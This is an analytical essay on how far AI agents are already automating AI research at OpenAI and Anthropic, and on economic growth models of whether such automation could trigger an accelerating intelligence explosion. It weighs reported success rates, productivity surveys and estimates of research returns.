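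The agents found the argument, but people chose the problems, decided which one to concentrate on and arranged the exchange of ideas. The report also gives no evidence that 10,000 agents were necessary. The technology writer Ramez Naam points out that the number of agents does not show what the extra ones contributed. OpenAI describes no run with fewer agents for comparison, and controlled experiments have found diminishing returns as teams grow.

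OpenAI put the cost in the millions of dollars, according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). The agents wrote about 300 billion tokens across all the problems. Willison calculates that this would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public price, but the agents used a newer, unreleased model whose running cost is unknown. The 130 billion tokens for Navier–Stokes would cost about $6.5 million at the same price.

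OpenAI published the Lean version with the proof, so outsiders can check the proof in Lean. They also have to confirm that the formal statement matches Clay's problem, which Lean can't do. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* presented the problem as solved. International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours* reported in the week of the announcement that nobody had independently verified the proof and that Clay had not accepted it.

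A separate dispute concerns how much the agents benefited from other people's work. The rumours had come from the work of Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026) reports that they had spent nearly a year on closely related problems, with help from OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before its release. It thinks anonymised data from their use of its products is unlikely to have helped improve its models, but cannot rule this out. If the agents did benefit from the pair's work, the proof could still be correct, but it would be weaker evidence that agents can solve a problem on which no expert has recently made progress.

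### Successes out of a known number of attempts

OpenAI tried all six open Clay problems and claims to have solved one. It moved agents away from the other five once Navier–Stokes looked promising, so the six problems didn't receive equal effort and the result shouldn't be read as a success rate of one in six. The 722 mathematical manuscripts that OpenAI published in October 2026 aren't enough to calculate a success rate either. That would also require the number of problems the system attempted and the number of correct proofs.

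FrontierMath Erdős, a test from Epoch AI, has a fixed list of 68 open maths problems associated with Paul Erdős. The best model solved two of them (3%) within the fixed budget and reportedly five (7%) across all attempts, at more than $220,000 of compute. If that sum covers all the attempts, the compute cost an average of more than $44,000 per solved problem. A report on only the five proofs would have looked impressive, but readers would not have known about the 63 unsolved problems.

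## What AI laboratories measure in their own research

AI companies keep records of the work their researchers give to agents, so they can count failures as well as successes. OpenAI published its first results from such records on 6 September 2026 and a fuller account on 18 November. In September it also announced that it had built an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

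### How OpenAI estimates success

The tasks are those that OpenAI's research staff gave to coding agents, so they are closer to real work than benchmark tasks are. For the September report, OpenAI used an AI agent to judge whether the coding agents had succeeded at each task, and grouped the tasks by the estimated time a person would have needed. OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome remained uncertain.

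This exclusion probably biases the sample towards checkable work, because a badly chosen experiment may not leave the clear record that a crashed program does. The judge is also a language model, a type of scorer that Chen, Wang and Qu rank below tests and compilers.

The November figures use an updated method and cover March to October. OpenAI estimates that over those months the share of tasks agents completed on their own rose from 23% to 46% for work that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for work that would take four to eight hours.

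The rates differ widely by type of work. The table combines OpenAI's examples with two more from *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), published by the Russian technology site iXBT.

| Type of work | Completed without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and test models | 29% |
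| Writing inference and serving code | 25% |

Serving code passes users' requests to a trained model and returns its answers. For broader categories between August and October, TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives rates of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

Some of the rise since March may come from changes in what researchers delegate, as OpenAI acknowledges. Suppose agents' success rates stay at 80% on monitoring tasks and 25% on coding tasks. If monitoring grows from 10% to 40% of the work and coding makes up the rest, the overall success rate rises from about 31% to 47%, although the agents are no better at either task. A similar shift may have happened at OpenAI. Its September report shows that agents' work on technical help and monitoring, the two types with the highest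 success rates in the table, grew notably between January and August.

Researchers who trust their agents more may also give them harder problems, which would lower the rate. OpenAI's grouping of tasks by length doesn't remove either effect. Still, the rate for four-to-eight-hour tasks nearly tripled in seven months, and the mix of tasks would have to change greatly to produce that without any improvement in the agents.

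### From half the time to most of the time

An agent that succeeds 46% of the time may not save much work if a person has to find out which tasks it got right. TechRadar reports that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take a person considerable effort to correct. Agents also often need help during a task. In OpenAI's September data, people stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

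Ramez Naam looks at how long a task can be before agents fail more than one time in five. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, he found that OpenAI's agents succeeded without help on 86% of tasks that would take a person under 15 minutes. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he puts the task length at which agents succeed 80% of the time at about 16 minutes for the November data, after adjusting upwards for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faults in the agents' tools. He estimates about nine minutes for Google, based on a similar chart that Google DeepMind published with its Gemini 4 Argon model.

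When Naam converts the models' benchmark scores to METR's scale, he gets a task length 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. He concludes that the best-known forecasts of AI progress are badly misleading.

Much of this gap may arise because the two scales are based on different people's speeds. METR's times come from generally skilled programmers, and Naam notes that an expert in the relevant field could be as much as ten times faster. If the estimates for OpenAI and Google reflect their own experts' speed, a tenfold correction would reduce the gaps to about threefold and fourfold. It is harder to explain in this way why OpenAI's 80% point, as Naam also found, grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict. Researchers may have delegated harder work over those months, but the published figures can't show whether they did.

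### What agents cost and what staff think they are worth

OpenAI's use of agents has grown much faster than the agents' success rates. The median researcher used a little over $600 of model output a day at public prices in mid-August, $1,500 in September and $2,400 in October. At the October rate, 250 working days of use comes to $600,000. A researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000 a day in October. OpenAI's own costs are probably lower than its list prices.

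iXBT reports that agents' daily running time also rose between May and October, from 0.5 to 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher. An agent-workday is eight hours of continuous work by one agent. By mid-October, more than two-thirds of researchers sometimes ran at least four agents at once, and over 10% ran at least 16.

OpenAI asked 101 members of its research staff what they would give up for three months to keep the best coding agents. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. Infobae, a Spanish-language news site, describes another poll in which 27 of 28 researchers preferred working with the newest internal model to having both a mid-career human engineer and a model from 2024.

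The headcount answer implies that agents multiply each person's output by roughly 1.7, if a team's output is proportional to its size. Someone who would give up four of ten colleagues believes that six people with agents do as much as ten without, so each person's output would rise by a factor of 10/6. If the last few people on a team add less than the first few, the implied gain is smaller.

Anthropic's staff gave far higher estimates. In informal Slack polls, users of the company's most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* By the same arithmetic, a 12-fold gain would make it worth giving up more than 90% of one's colleagues. The two companies asked different questions about different models, but the true gains probably don't differ this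 much.

METR reviewed the Anthropic polls and considered them very weak evidence. As Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains, staff answered with little effort, and a faster individual doesn't make the whole company faster by the same factor. METR had raised a similar concern about a staff survey in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, citing its own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers. OpenAI's trade-off question is somewhat better because it makes people weigh agents against something they value, but the choice is still hypothetical.

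### Who had the ideas

OpenAI also asked researchers where the main ideas behind its recent models had come from. Staff who worked on pre-training (the first and longest stage of training) for GPT-6 Astra, released in September, credited people with every central idea they named. Models had helped to implement those ideas.

Pre-training researchers gave different answers about GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out on the same day as the November report. Infobae reports that they described developing ideas in conversation with Codex. One credited Codex with key insights, and another said that the main idea was his own but had only begun to work well after Codex suggested a change. Staff in post-training and safety monitoring still credited people with all the main ideas for both models.

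These are recollections, and it's hard to divide credit for an idea that emerged from a conversation. The evidence for a change between the two models also comes from a few people's accounts. But other evidence from OpenAI supports the same conclusion. Very little of what its agents wrote up to August was high-level planning, and researchers still think they are better than the agents at choosing which ideas to pursue. One researcher had no confidence that this advantage would last.

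Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that the newer model is the first OpenAI has released to outside users with a rating of High for AI self-improvement, the level below Critical in the company's risk framework.

### Anthropic's index

Anthropic measures how much of the work its model Claude does, rather than how often Claude succeeds. Its R&D Automation Index, introduced in a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, grades work on AI research by the model's role in it. At level AL4, Claude "leads", which means it can complete most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises. Claude led under 1% of the work in February and 26% in August.

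The level below is collaboration. Naam reads Anthropic's chart as showing that Claude collaborated on or led more than 90% of the work, so collaboration must account for at least 64%. Anthropic recorded no fully autonomous work, which is the top level of the scale.

Anthropic acknowledges that it used its own models to make these ratings. A model might overrate work by a related model, or miss guidance that a person gave outside the recorded session. Comparing a sample of the ratings with those of outside engineers would show how large any such errors are. The sharp rise may also exaggerate the change in Claude's abilities. If most work was already near the boundary between collaborating and leading, a modest improvement could move a quarter of it across.

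### Has AI doubled the pace?

Anthropic also estimates how quickly its models are improving, because a company's researchers could delegate most of their work and still make progress at the old rate. The system card for Claude Opus 5.5, published with the model in September, put the pace at at least 1.5 times the earlier rate. The card for the smaller Haiku 5.5 put it at 1.7 times, and Anthropic did not claim in either card that the pace had doubled.

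From mid-August to late October, METR examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed around 15 staff. Its review, published on 5 November, uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. The main result, quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, is that the score has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). This estimate is higher than the one in the Haiku card because it includes newer, unreleased models.

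METR is confident that Anthropic's training compute did not begin to grow faster over this period. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. If AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old rate. The same calculation gives 1.4 at the lower end of the confidence interval and 2.4 at the upper end. AI alone may therefore have doubled the pace of Anthropic's progress, but the review's central estimate is lower.

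The question matters in practice because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration", which METR's Ajeya Cotra thinks the company has already crossed. METR also judged that Anthropic's public August risk report "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

There are several reasons to treat the 1.9 figure with caution. METR itself warns that the index measures tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate progress on other work. The company's earlier rate of progress may have been unusually low, which would make an ordinary rate look fast. Naam argues that much of the acceleration in Anthropic's public record came from catching up with competitors. This kind of scepticism is reasonable for released models alone, where most of the change could be a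 single jump with Claude Mythos. Mowshowitz argues that the unreleased models rule out that explanation.

Outsiders can't settle the dispute because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that this makes the review harder to check. He says the removed details are commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. He agrees that AI is speeding up the company's research but thinks it's hard to say exactly how much.

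### Why progress lags behind agent use

The gap between agent use and measured progress is even larger at OpenAI. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents* reports that a typical research employee's agent output has risen 124-fold since December. Code per contributor rose only several-fold from its pre-2025 level. Experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, but OpenAI notes that its available computing power had also grown significantly.

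OpenAI's models have improved only slightly faster than the industry trend. On OpenAI's own version of the Epoch index, they gained 16.4 points a year from August 2025, 17% more than the 14 points a year that Epoch AI measured for the leading models since late 2024. Even this lead is uncertain, because the two indexes use different benchmarks and OpenAI's models score better on OpenAI's version.

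The 124-fold rise overstates how much people's work changed, because the typical researcher hardly used agents in December. Heavier use of agents also takes time to affect released models, so a model released in September benefited little from agents that its developers began to use heavily in August. Some effort moved to work that a capability index doesn't measure, such as safety and alignment, where OpenAI reports that documented staff time rose by 77% between January and September.

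Computing power is another limit, because an agent can write the code for ten experiments in an afternoon but still needs chips to run them. An episode in August suggests that chips were scarcer than ideas for using them. After early tests suggested that Astra might have dangerous hacking abilities, OpenAI restricted where researchers could run it, and the computing power they gave to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in a week. The computing power they used for other models rose by 17.2%, which took up about 85% of the freed capacity. If researchers had been short of experiments to run, more of those chips would probably have stood idle.

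Even so, a rise in code may imply a substantial rise in research. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, tried several economic models and concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers.

Eight times as much code could correspond to about twice as much research. Suppose research output is a weighted product of code and everything else, such as planning and interpreting results. If code has a weight of one-third and everything else stays the same, output doubles, because 8^(1/3) = 2. With a weight of one-fifth, it rises only about 1.5 times.

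Kwa assumes that each new line is as good and as concise as the code people wrote before 2025. If agents need twice as many lines for the same function, the eightfold rise amounts to a fourfold one, and output in the example grows by a factor of about 1.6 instead of 2. Colleagues at METR disagree with his assumptions and his conclusion.

### Expert kernels and ordinary inference code

JustGoal's agent beat the best open-source kernels on 8 of 10 operations, and Claude sped up the training code in Anthropic's test 52-fold. But OpenAI's agents finish only a quarter of their inference and serving tasks without help, even though that work also aims to make models run faster or more cheaply.

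The two results are based on different measures of success. A kernel experiment reports the best program from many attempts, while OpenAI counts whether an agent completed a researcher's request without help. If each attempt at a serving task had an independent 25% chance of success and a reliable test could identify a working result, at least one of eight attempts would succeed about 90% of the time (1 − 0.75⁸). Real attempts aren't independent, because an agent that misunderstands a request or a piece of code may repeat the mistake on every attempt. Still, the two results would seem somewhat less contradictory if OpenAI's agents could make repeated attempts and have each one checked by a good scorer.

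The number of conditions a change has to satisfy at once seems to matter more than the size of the codebase, which can't be the whole explanation because agents ported all of Bun. JustGoal's agent, for example, did much worse when it had to cover every input shape in one session. Serving code has to handle varied prompts and batch sizes, and a change to one part can slow down or break another. Bun's parts were similarly connected, but its agents had over a million checks to detect when they had broken something.

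Unclear success criteria are a plausible explanation for some of OpenAI's results. An agent that monitors a training run can usually see whether the run has stopped or its loss has jumped, while one that builds a training environment has to decide what counts as good performance. But unclear criteria don't explain why agents launch training runs successfully only 35% of the time, since it's fairly obvious whether a run has started properly. Perhaps launches fail because they depend on many settings and on machines that other people are using. Naam's adjusted figure of 16 minutes also suggests that ambiguous requests aren't the main problem, provided he allowed enough for them.

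There is less evidence that researchers delegate especially hard inference tasks. They may, since OpenAI's engineers have probably already made the easy improvements to code that serves so many users. In AlphaLab's kernel tests, agents also did worst where experts had already tuned the code. But delegating harder tasks explains changes in the success rate over time better than it explains the difference between types of work, unless inference engineers delegate much more boldly than their colleagues. OpenAI could test this explanation by giving every new model the same fixed set of past tasks.

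The kernel and Bun results suggest a more direct experiment, in which agents retry inference tasks they failed, this time with thorough tests and a timer. If most of the failures disappeared, a company could automate far more of this work by investing in scorers. People would still have to build many of those scorers, because OpenAI's agents succeed only 29% of the time at building environments to train and test models.

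## Economic models of AI research that speeds itself up

Agents can make AI research faster without making it keep accelerating. If a laboratory's agents double its pace and the next generation of agents adds nothing, research stays at twice the old rate. For progress to keep accelerating, each improvement in AI has to bring the next one sooner, even though the next one is usually harder to find. Economists weigh these two effects using a model of innovation that Charles Jones published in 1995.

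### The growth model

Let A be the level of AI software and L the amount of research labour. The model gives the growth rate of A, its proportional increase per year, as

growth rate = c · L^λ · A^(−β),

where c is a constant. The exponent λ is the return to extra researchers. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers improve the software twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, they improve it only 1.4 times as fast, perhaps because they duplicate one another's work. The exponent β shows how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, each doubling of A halves the growth rate that a given number of researchers can achieve.

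Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Researchers disagree about whether A should measure efficiency or capability, but in this model a doubling of A means that the same chips do twice as much research. L is then proportional to A, and the growth rate becomes proportional to

A^(λ − β).

Growth speeds up as the software improves if λ is greater than β, and slows down if λ is smaller. Each doubling of A takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the one before. Economists often use the ratio r = λ/β, which is above 1 exactly when growth accelerates.

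*Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) works through an example on each side of the threshold. Every AI researcher writes one paper a month, so λ is 1. Once they have written enough papers, the software becomes twice as efficient, and the same chips can run twice as many researchers.

| Doubling | AI researchers | Papers needed (slowing) | Months (slowing) | Papers needed (accelerating) | Months (accelerating) |
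|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Second | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Third | 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |
| Fourth | 8 | 54 | 6.8 | 6.8 | 0.8 |

In the slowing case, each doubling needs three times as many papers as the last, which makes β about 1.58. The workforce only doubles, so each doubling takes 1.5 times as long as the last. In the accelerating case, each doubling needs 1.5 times as many papers, β is about 0.58, and each doubling takes 75% as long as the last. With a first doubling of two months, these times add up to 2 / (1 − 0.75) = 8 months, by which point progress would be infinite under the formula. Physical limits would push r below 1 before then, but nobody knows how much the software could improve first.

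Progress can be fast even when it is slowing. If r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month, five doublings take about 300 days and make the software 32 times better. Eth and Davidson consider this roughly comparable to a year of progress today, which also includes hardware improvements.

### Estimates of r

Past growth rates give an estimate of r. If software improves at a steady rate while the number of researchers also grows at a steady rate, the added researchers must exactly offset the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. In the model, r then equals the software's rate of improvement divided by the growth rate of the number of researchers.

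Eth and Davidson, writing for the research organisation Forethought, use several such estimates from Epoch AI. The central values are 1.4 for image recognition (with a 90% range from 0.8 to 2.4), 0.8 for computer chess and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. They raise their overall estimate to between 1 and 4 to allow for improvements that the data leave out, then cut it to between 0.5 and 2 because the hardware would stay fixed. Both adjustments rest largely on judgement. They give a 30% to 60% chance that software progress would accelerate explosively once AI had fully automated AI research, if hardware stayed fixed and people did not intervene. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a different model and gets a similar result, with an explosion in 49% of simulations.

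In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) average estimates from three areas of AI research to get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so r is about 1.4 and each doubling takes 76% as long as the last. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, a recent estimate for today's software, progress would be ten times as fast after about 17 months. The calculation assumes full automation and ignores limits on compute and data.

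The co-authors include Eth, Davidson, and two pioneers of modern AI, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Both papers rely heavily on estimates from Epoch researchers, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. The estimates are also imprecise, and in two of the three areas the 90% range for r includes values below 1.

Naam points out that Chan and colleagues assume extra researchers have a very large effect, with a doubling of labour multiplying the rate of improvement by about 2.6. Their paper does not give this figure, but it follows from their λ of 1.40, since 2^1.40 ≈ 2.6. Such a large effect is surprising because Chan and colleagues expect additional researchers to duplicate some work. One possible explanation is that computing power grew along with the workforce, so the estimate includes gains that came from chips rather than researchers. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that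 this could make r too high.

A smaller λ would not necessarily stop the acceleration. The historical growth rates fix the ratio of λ to β, so if extra researchers contributed less than the estimate implies, the difficulty of finding new ideas must also have risen more slowly. Halving both exponents leaves r unchanged but makes progress accelerate more gradually. Progress would then take about 32 months to become ten times as fast, instead of 17. Reaching that speed would require the software to improve about 130,000-fold instead of about 370-fold, so it would be much more likely to hit some limit first.

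### Compute for experiments

Researchers also need chips to test their ideas. If every useful experiment needs ten chips and a laboratory has 1,000, it can run only 100 at a time, no matter how many AI researchers it has. Better researchers can choose better experiments, but they can't replace experiments altogether.

A simple way to add this limit is to replace L in the model with L^a · E^(1 − a), where E is compute for experiments and a is the importance of labour. If E stays fixed, the return to labour falls from λ to aλ. With Chan and colleagues' values, growth accelerates only if a is above 0.72.

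Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, show that if a company chooses its inputs to minimise costs, *a* equals labour's share of its research spending. They cite an estimate that salaries were about a third of the cost of training models. If *a* is one-third, *aλ* is 0.47, well below *β*. But spending shares from when people did the research may be a poor guide to those in a laboratory with millions of AI researchers.

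Better software can relax the limit by reducing the compute each experiment needs. If useful experiments stay the same size, each doubling of training efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many. E then effectively grows with A, and the feedback returns to full strength. But if experiments have to grow in step with the largest models, this gain disappears. Chan and colleagues conclude from limited data that software alone could not produce an explosion in that case.

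The outcome therefore depends on how much researchers can learn about large models from small experiments. Eth and Davidson note that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. Researchers can thus sometimes extrapolate across large differences in scale, but forecasting how a chosen recipe will perform is probably easier than finding out which new ideas work at full size. Karpathy's test of the autoresearch changes covered only about an eightfold difference in model size.

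Eth and Davidson suggest other ways around the limit. AI researchers could find bugs before an experiment starts, stop it as soon as the result is clear, or concentrate on prompts and tools that need little training. Eth and Davidson expect progress to be slower with these workarounds than it would be with enough chips.

Growing computing power may also have made past algorithms useful. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings much larger gains with a lot of training compute than with a little. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which capability equals min(A, T) · T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. Once A exceeds T, better algorithms don't raise capability until the laboratory has more chips. But researchers may have found algorithms that depend on large amounts of compute because they expected to have more chips.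 If computing power stopped growing, they might look for different ones.

In practice, a successful AI company would use revenue from better models to buy more chips, which would help it produce still better models. Cunningham and colleagues show that this economic feedback could sustain acceleration even where software feedback alone could not. The economic feedback would be slower, because companies need time to build chip factories and data centres.

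### The time training takes

Training a leading model can take three months or more. AI researchers might find an improvement in an afternoon, but if it requires a new model, they can't benefit from it until training finishes.

Eth and Davidson argue that this would delay an explosion without preventing it, as long as each training run is shorter than the last. If each run takes a fraction k of the time of the one before, any number of runs can fit into

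first run / (1 − k).

If the first run takes two months, the total is 20 months for a k of 0.9 and 8 months for a k of 0.75. Davidson separately estimated that retraining would make the period between full automation and strongly superhuman AI one to three times as long.

However, shortening training runs leaves less of an efficiency gain for improving the model. In one of Eth and Davidson's examples, training becomes 30 times as efficient, and the developer makes the run a third as long and the model's training budget effectively ten times as large. Only about two-thirds of the gain, measured in doublings, goes into a better model. If the AI workforce grew only with that part, Chan and colleagues' λ of 1.40 would in effect fall to 0.95, just below their β. A developer could then shorten its training runs or keep progress accelerating, but not both. Eth and Davidson accept that this conflict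 is possible.

Developers can also improve an existing model through further training, better tools or better instructions. Chan and colleagues see this as a possible way to avoid long training runs, but they know of no direct evidence on how much it can improve a model.

### Limits on working in parallel

In the growth model, as long as λ is positive, enough researchers can produce any amount of progress in any amount of time, however short. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, considers this implausible. He gives the example of doubling a robot factory's productivity. Even an unlimited number of today's engineers couldn't do it in ten minutes, because they would have to design changes, install them, test them and then repeat the process.

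Automation could greatly enlarge the research workforce. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day and that an AI needs about 500,000 tokens to do a day of a researcher's work. At that rate, OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, with a plausible range of 2 million to 200 million. The estimate assumes that expert-level AI would cost no more to run than today's models.

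Trammell, an economist at Epoch AI, adds a second quantity to the model, which he calls parallelisation technology. It covers the tools and methods that let researchers divide work, coordinate it and combine the results. Useful research effort is then either the available labour or the amount that current methods can absorb, whichever is smaller. The outcome depends on how quickly those methods improve:

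- If they keep up with the growing workforce, the standard model still holds.
- If they improve more slowly than the workforce grows but faster than technology as a whole, progress still explodes, but later.
- If they improve only fast enough to support steady exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once without causing continued acceleration.

Two things limit how much researchers can do in parallel. Some calculations depend on earlier ones, so a training run takes a minimum amount of time even with unlimited chips. The researchers also need different plans and a way to learn from one another's results. Copies of one model tend to think alike, and Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr.

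AI researchers also have advantages, because they can share code and complete records of their experiments, and a new copy needs no training. Trammell expects the change from human to AI researchers to bring a large one-off improvement in coordination, and he still thinks automated research would probably lead to a technological explosion. But historical data provide little evidence about the ceiling, because a shortage of researchers usually limited progress first.

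The agent experiments show that better organisation can raise the limit on what a group of agents can achieve. Wang and colleagues' 100 agents, for example, did better in ten teams than in one. Nobody knows whether methods of organising agents can improve quickly enough to make use of millions of them.

### What teams of agents reveal about λ

Naam uses experiments with agent teams to argue that the returns to extra agents are logarithmic or weaker. With logarithmic returns, going from 10 agents to 100 adds as much as going from 100 to 1,000. In the growth model, λ then shrinks as the workforce L grows. If the rate of progress is proportional to the logarithm of L, the effective λ is 1/ln L, which is about 0.22 for 100 agents and 0.07 for a million. Any fixed β above zero eventually exceeds the effective λ, so progress can't keep accelerating.

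This argument has a gap, because the experiments measure how high a team scores on a fixed task, while λ describes how quickly research advances. Suppose reaching one point on a task takes 1 agent-hour of work, two points take 10 and three points take 100. If agents divide the work perfectly, then in one hour a single agent scores one point, ten agents score two and 100 agents score three. Scores rise logarithmically with the number of agents, yet λ is 1, because ten agents do in one hour what one agent does in ten hours. Scores flatten only because the task gets harder, which β already accounts for in the model. A maximum score also flattens scores.

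Trammell makes the same distinction when he proposes an experiment. Researchers would give larger and larger groups of agents a problem such as the NanoGPT speedrun for a fixed period, and look for the group size beyond which extra agents mostly duplicate work. They would then measure how much better coordination tools change that size. The experiment would have to separate the limits of parallel work from the growing difficulty of finding another improvement.

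Comparing how long different numbers of agents take to reach the same result gives a better estimate of λ. Eight robots learned to push a block into place in about two hours, while one robot took five, which implies a λ of about 0.44. On the simulated-chip kernel, 15 workers took 14.8 hours to match the result one worker reached in 98.1, which implies about 0.70. Both values are well below 1.40, but neither suggests logarithmic returns. In Meta's system for data-science competitions, eight agents working for three hours slightly outscored one agent working for 24, so λ was at least 1 over that range. These estimates cover no more than 15 agents, and a lone agent that stalls during a long run inflates the estimate.

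A research field also contains many problems that its workforce can divide up. If ten agents make one unit of progress on a problem and 100 agents make two, the implied λ is only 0.3. But if there are ten equally valuable problems, 100 agents can split into groups of ten, one per problem, and make ten units of progress, for a λ of 1. Experiments on a single task can't detect this benefit.

This benefit is limited because researchers usually start with the most valuable problems, so later ones are worth less. Some problems also appear only after someone has solved an earlier one, and many gains don't add together. Results from one task therefore tend to understate λ for a field that still has good problems left, but they don't justify using the historical λ for a workforce thousands of times larger. Both Naam and Chan et al. extrapolate far beyond their data.

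Naam's argument is stronger when he distinguishes speed from ability. He accepts that more agents finish many problems sooner, but he thinks they add little ability to solve harder ones. He expects self-sustaining improvement to require conceptual breakthroughs, and if the next one needs an idea that no current model can produce, extra copies won't help. Consistent with his view, pre-training researchers at OpenAI attributed every central idea they named for GPT-6 Astra to people, although some credited Codex with a larger role in the next model.

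### How strong the feedback is now

The growth model describes AI that does all the research. Cunningham and colleagues, most of them academic economists, ask whether the feedback is already strong enough for progress to accelerate on its own while people still do much of the work. They multiply three quantities: how much software improves when research effort rises, how much AI capability rises when software improves, and how much research effort rises when AI becomes more capable. The product must be above 1 for progress to accelerate on its own.

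They set the first quantity to 1, because software efficiency and research effort have both grown about threefold a year. For the second, they use the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which an extra point takes roughly 15% more effective compute. The feedback is therefore strong enough only if each extra point of capability raises research effort by at least 15%. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research at least 15% more productive.

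The actual figure appears to be lower. Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive, and Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. If the whole gain came from those 16 points, each point multiplied productivity by 4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09, an increase of about 9%. The feedback would then be about 60% as strong as necessary. Naam's own calibration is much lower, between 10% and 20% of the necessary strength.

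Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, which would make the feedback even weaker. The staff were also describing a different model, Claude Mythos Preview. But an average over 16 points can hide a recent rise. If productivity doubled over the last five points alone, each of those points raised it by 15%, enough to reach the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect the effect to be growing.

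The threshold is also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of software progress that range from 1.5-fold a year for small-scale pre-training to tenfold for all stages of development. Any estimate below threefold would raise the threshold. If the tenfold figure is right and research effort has still grown threefold, the threshold falls from 15% to about 7%, and the estimated 9% exceeds it. But research effort may now be growing faster than threefold, which would raise the threshold again. OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used to run coding agents rose 100-fold in six months.

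The conclusion that feedback is still too weak therefore depends on which estimates are used. In a note for METR, two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

Progress might also accelerate for a while and then stop. Cunningham and colleagues expect such growth spurts because AI helps with some parts of model development more than others, probably most where results are easy to check. By Amdahl's law, if one process uses half of a system's compute, improving it can at most double the efficiency of the whole, and further gains must come from elsewhere. Some improvements also have a low ceiling. For example, a kernel that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast on that chip.

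### The work that people keep

People may continue to do part of the research for a long time. If they keep doing a fixed 5% of the work at the old pace, Amdahl's law limits the overall speedup to 20 times, however fast the AI becomes. Eth and Davidson note that researchers could move to that 5% and put about 20 times as much effort into it. That would speed up the 5% too, but only until everyone had moved. After that, progress would keep accelerating only if AI took over more of the work. Chan and colleagues cite theoretical work in which sufficiently fast automation overcomes such bottlenecks, but they have no data on which tasks will remain difficult to automate.

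In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argues that this kind of friction will keep progress closer to linear than exponential. He agrees that models already help improve their successors, but he thinks each round loses some of the benefit. Agents are good at improving a single measure, such as the error of a small model, while the best researchers combine many ideas that have to work together. He estimates that over 90% of the difficulty in post-training is gaining the last 1% to 3% of performance without making the model worse at other things.

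Lambert also doubts that researchers can direct large numbers of agents. One person can usefully run three or four, and some people can manage 30 or 40, but few could think of 300 worthwhile tasks a day. AI managers could get past this human limit by assigning the work themselves, but Lambert expects them to run short of worthwhile tasks soon afterwards, partly because copies of similar models produce similar ideas. He expects people to keep control of the largest experiments, since no company is likely to hand over billions of dollars of computing power without supervision.

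He puts no numbers on these losses, so his essay can't show whether they are large enough to keep r below 1. In the shadow evaluations, agents did all the engineering but chose poor experiments, which supports his point about single measures. His point about control concerns what companies will choose to do, which none of the growth models is designed to predict.

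## Whether efficiency or peak capability rises first

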